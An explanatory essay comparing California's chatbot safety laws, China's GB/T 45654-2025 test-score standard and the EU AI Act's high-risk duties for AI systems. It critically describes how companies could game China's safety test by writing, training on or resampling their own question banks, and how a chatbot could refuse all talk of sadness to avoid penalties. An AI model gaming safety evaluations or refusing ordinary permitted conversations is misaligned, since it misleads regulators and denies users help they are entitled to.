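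The missed referrals are the most worrying result for Adam's Law. A company can have a documented crisis protocol, an age-appropriate notice and a direct link to 988, and still fail to notice that a child needs them. The law requires these features but sets no minimum accuracy for the detector that triggers them.

### China's required test scores

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets minimum scores. It took effect in November 2025 and builds on a 2024 technical document. The prefix GB/T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But 2023 regulations require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, and a company that ignored the standard would have trouble passing.

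The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in high-stakes uses such as medicine. The company must build three question banks and test its service on samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
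| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last two requirements work well as a pair. A chatbot that refused everything would meet the first but not the second, so a company can't eliminate false negatives just by accepting more false positives. California's law has no equivalent, so a company worried about penalties there could make its chatbot refuse any conversation about sadness.

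The regulator needs to know what a bad answer looks like, but not how the filter works. A company can use refusal training, a classifier, a list of banned words or all three. Other parts of the standard prescribe methods, such as how to check training data, so it doesn't regulate only results.

The scores are easier to reach than they look, because the company writes the questions. It can train the model on them or fill the question banks with crude examples that any filter would catch. It could also repeat the test until it passes. A service that refuses 93% of the questions it should has roughly a 10% chance of scoring at least 95% on a random sample of 300. If the company draws five separate samples and reports the best one, the chance rises to about 40%. A regulator can prevent this by keeping its own secret questions and running the test itself.

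A more basic problem is that a government may measure something other than the safety users want. In China, a chatbot can lose marks for an accurate answer about a politically forbidden subject. A high score therefore reflects both compliance with the state's rules on speech and protection from harm, without separating the two. Another country could use the same method with different questions, but someone would still have to choose them. That would be fairly easy for instructions on making weapons and much harder for emotional dependence.

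### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on management rules for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, and AI for listed uses in fields such as hiring, credit, policing and education. Companion chatbots aren't a listed category. The maths tutor would probably count as high-risk if schools used it to grade pupils or to decide what they should learn next.

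Suppose the tutoring firm adds a grading feature. The Act requires it to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. One risk might be that the tutor undermarks pupils who write in a second language. The firm must estimate that risk, take measures against it, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. It must also judge any remaining risk acceptable, consider the effects on under-18s, and update the analysis as evidence arrives from classrooms. Other duties cover data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

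The main advantage of this approach is that the regulator doesn't need to know in advance that language is the problem. A legislature could never list the specific hazards of every grading tool, hiring filter and medical device. But the firm also chooses the threshold. If it decides that a gap of 15 percentage points between native speakers and other pupils is tolerable, a gap of 12 points passes. An official who disagrees has to show that the firm's judgment was unreasonable, which requires her to know a good deal about grading.

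Technical standards are supposed to narrow this discretion. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. Following a standard is much easier for a small firm than interpreting the Act alone. But this presumption also gives considerable influence to the committees that write the standards, and large companies can afford to send more people to them than schools or parents' groups can. A standard may also describe how to document a decision about acceptable risk without setting an acceptable level.

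For most of the listed uses, including education, the company does its own assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body unless the company has fully applied the recognised standards. AI in a medical device or another regulated product goes through whatever assessment that product already needs, which often involves an outside body. A company that breaks the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

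These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the standards weren't ready. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay is a drawback of writing general duties into law and leaving the details to standards. Without it, companies would have had to prove compliance with no agreed way of doing so, but for 16 more months schools can buy grading systems that don't yet have to meet any of these duties.

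### What the laws leave to the company

| | California's SB 1119 | China's standard | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities fix | Features, default settings and time limits | Minimum test scores | The steps of risk management |
| What the company decides | How sensitive its detector is and which measures are reasonable | The test questions and most of the filtering | Its thresholds and which remaining risks are acceptable |
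| Who checks first | An auditor, for companies above the revenue limit | The company or an assessor it hires, then the regulator | Usually the company |
| When it applies | Mostly from July 2027 | Since November 2025 | From December 2027 |

All three laws leave the company to build the safeguard, and none sets an exact limit on how often it may fail in real use. California's law comes closest to dictating the design, but its precise numbers are for minutes of use, which are easy to count. It leaves the company to judge whether a message is a real cry for help, which is harder. China's numbers apply to test questions, and the EU asks companies to choose their own numbers.

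Because these approaches have different weaknesses, combining them could help. An agency could keep California's crisis-line feature and add a secret test of how often it appears when psychiatrists think it should. It could also require a risk assessment for dangers that neither the feature nor the test covers. The agency would need clinical advisers and a budget, and would have to change the test questions often, but it wouldn't need to know how the company's detector works.

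No evidence yet shows that any of these laws has reduced harm. Adam's Law and the EU's high-risk duties haven't taken effect. SB 243 has been in force for 11 months, but companies don't have to start reporting annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027. Those reports will count crisis referrals, and a higher count could mean that chatbots recognise distress better or that more teenagers are in distress. China's pass rates are based on answers to test questions, so they don't measure what happens to users.

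Deaths would be a more direct measure, but a small improvement would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot and 100 of them would normally die by suicide in a year, for any reason. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about ten. A safeguard that prevented five deaths would be well worth having, but its effect would be indistinguishable from chance in a single year's figures.

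Missed referrals are easier to measure. The Youth AI Safety Institute could run its 201 crisis prompts again after July 2027, when the law will require the features that OpenAI chose to offer. If the miss rate were still above one in four, that would be strong evidence that requiring these features wasn't enough. A lower rate wouldn't prove that the law caused the improvement, since OpenAI has its own reasons to improve and the model will have changed.
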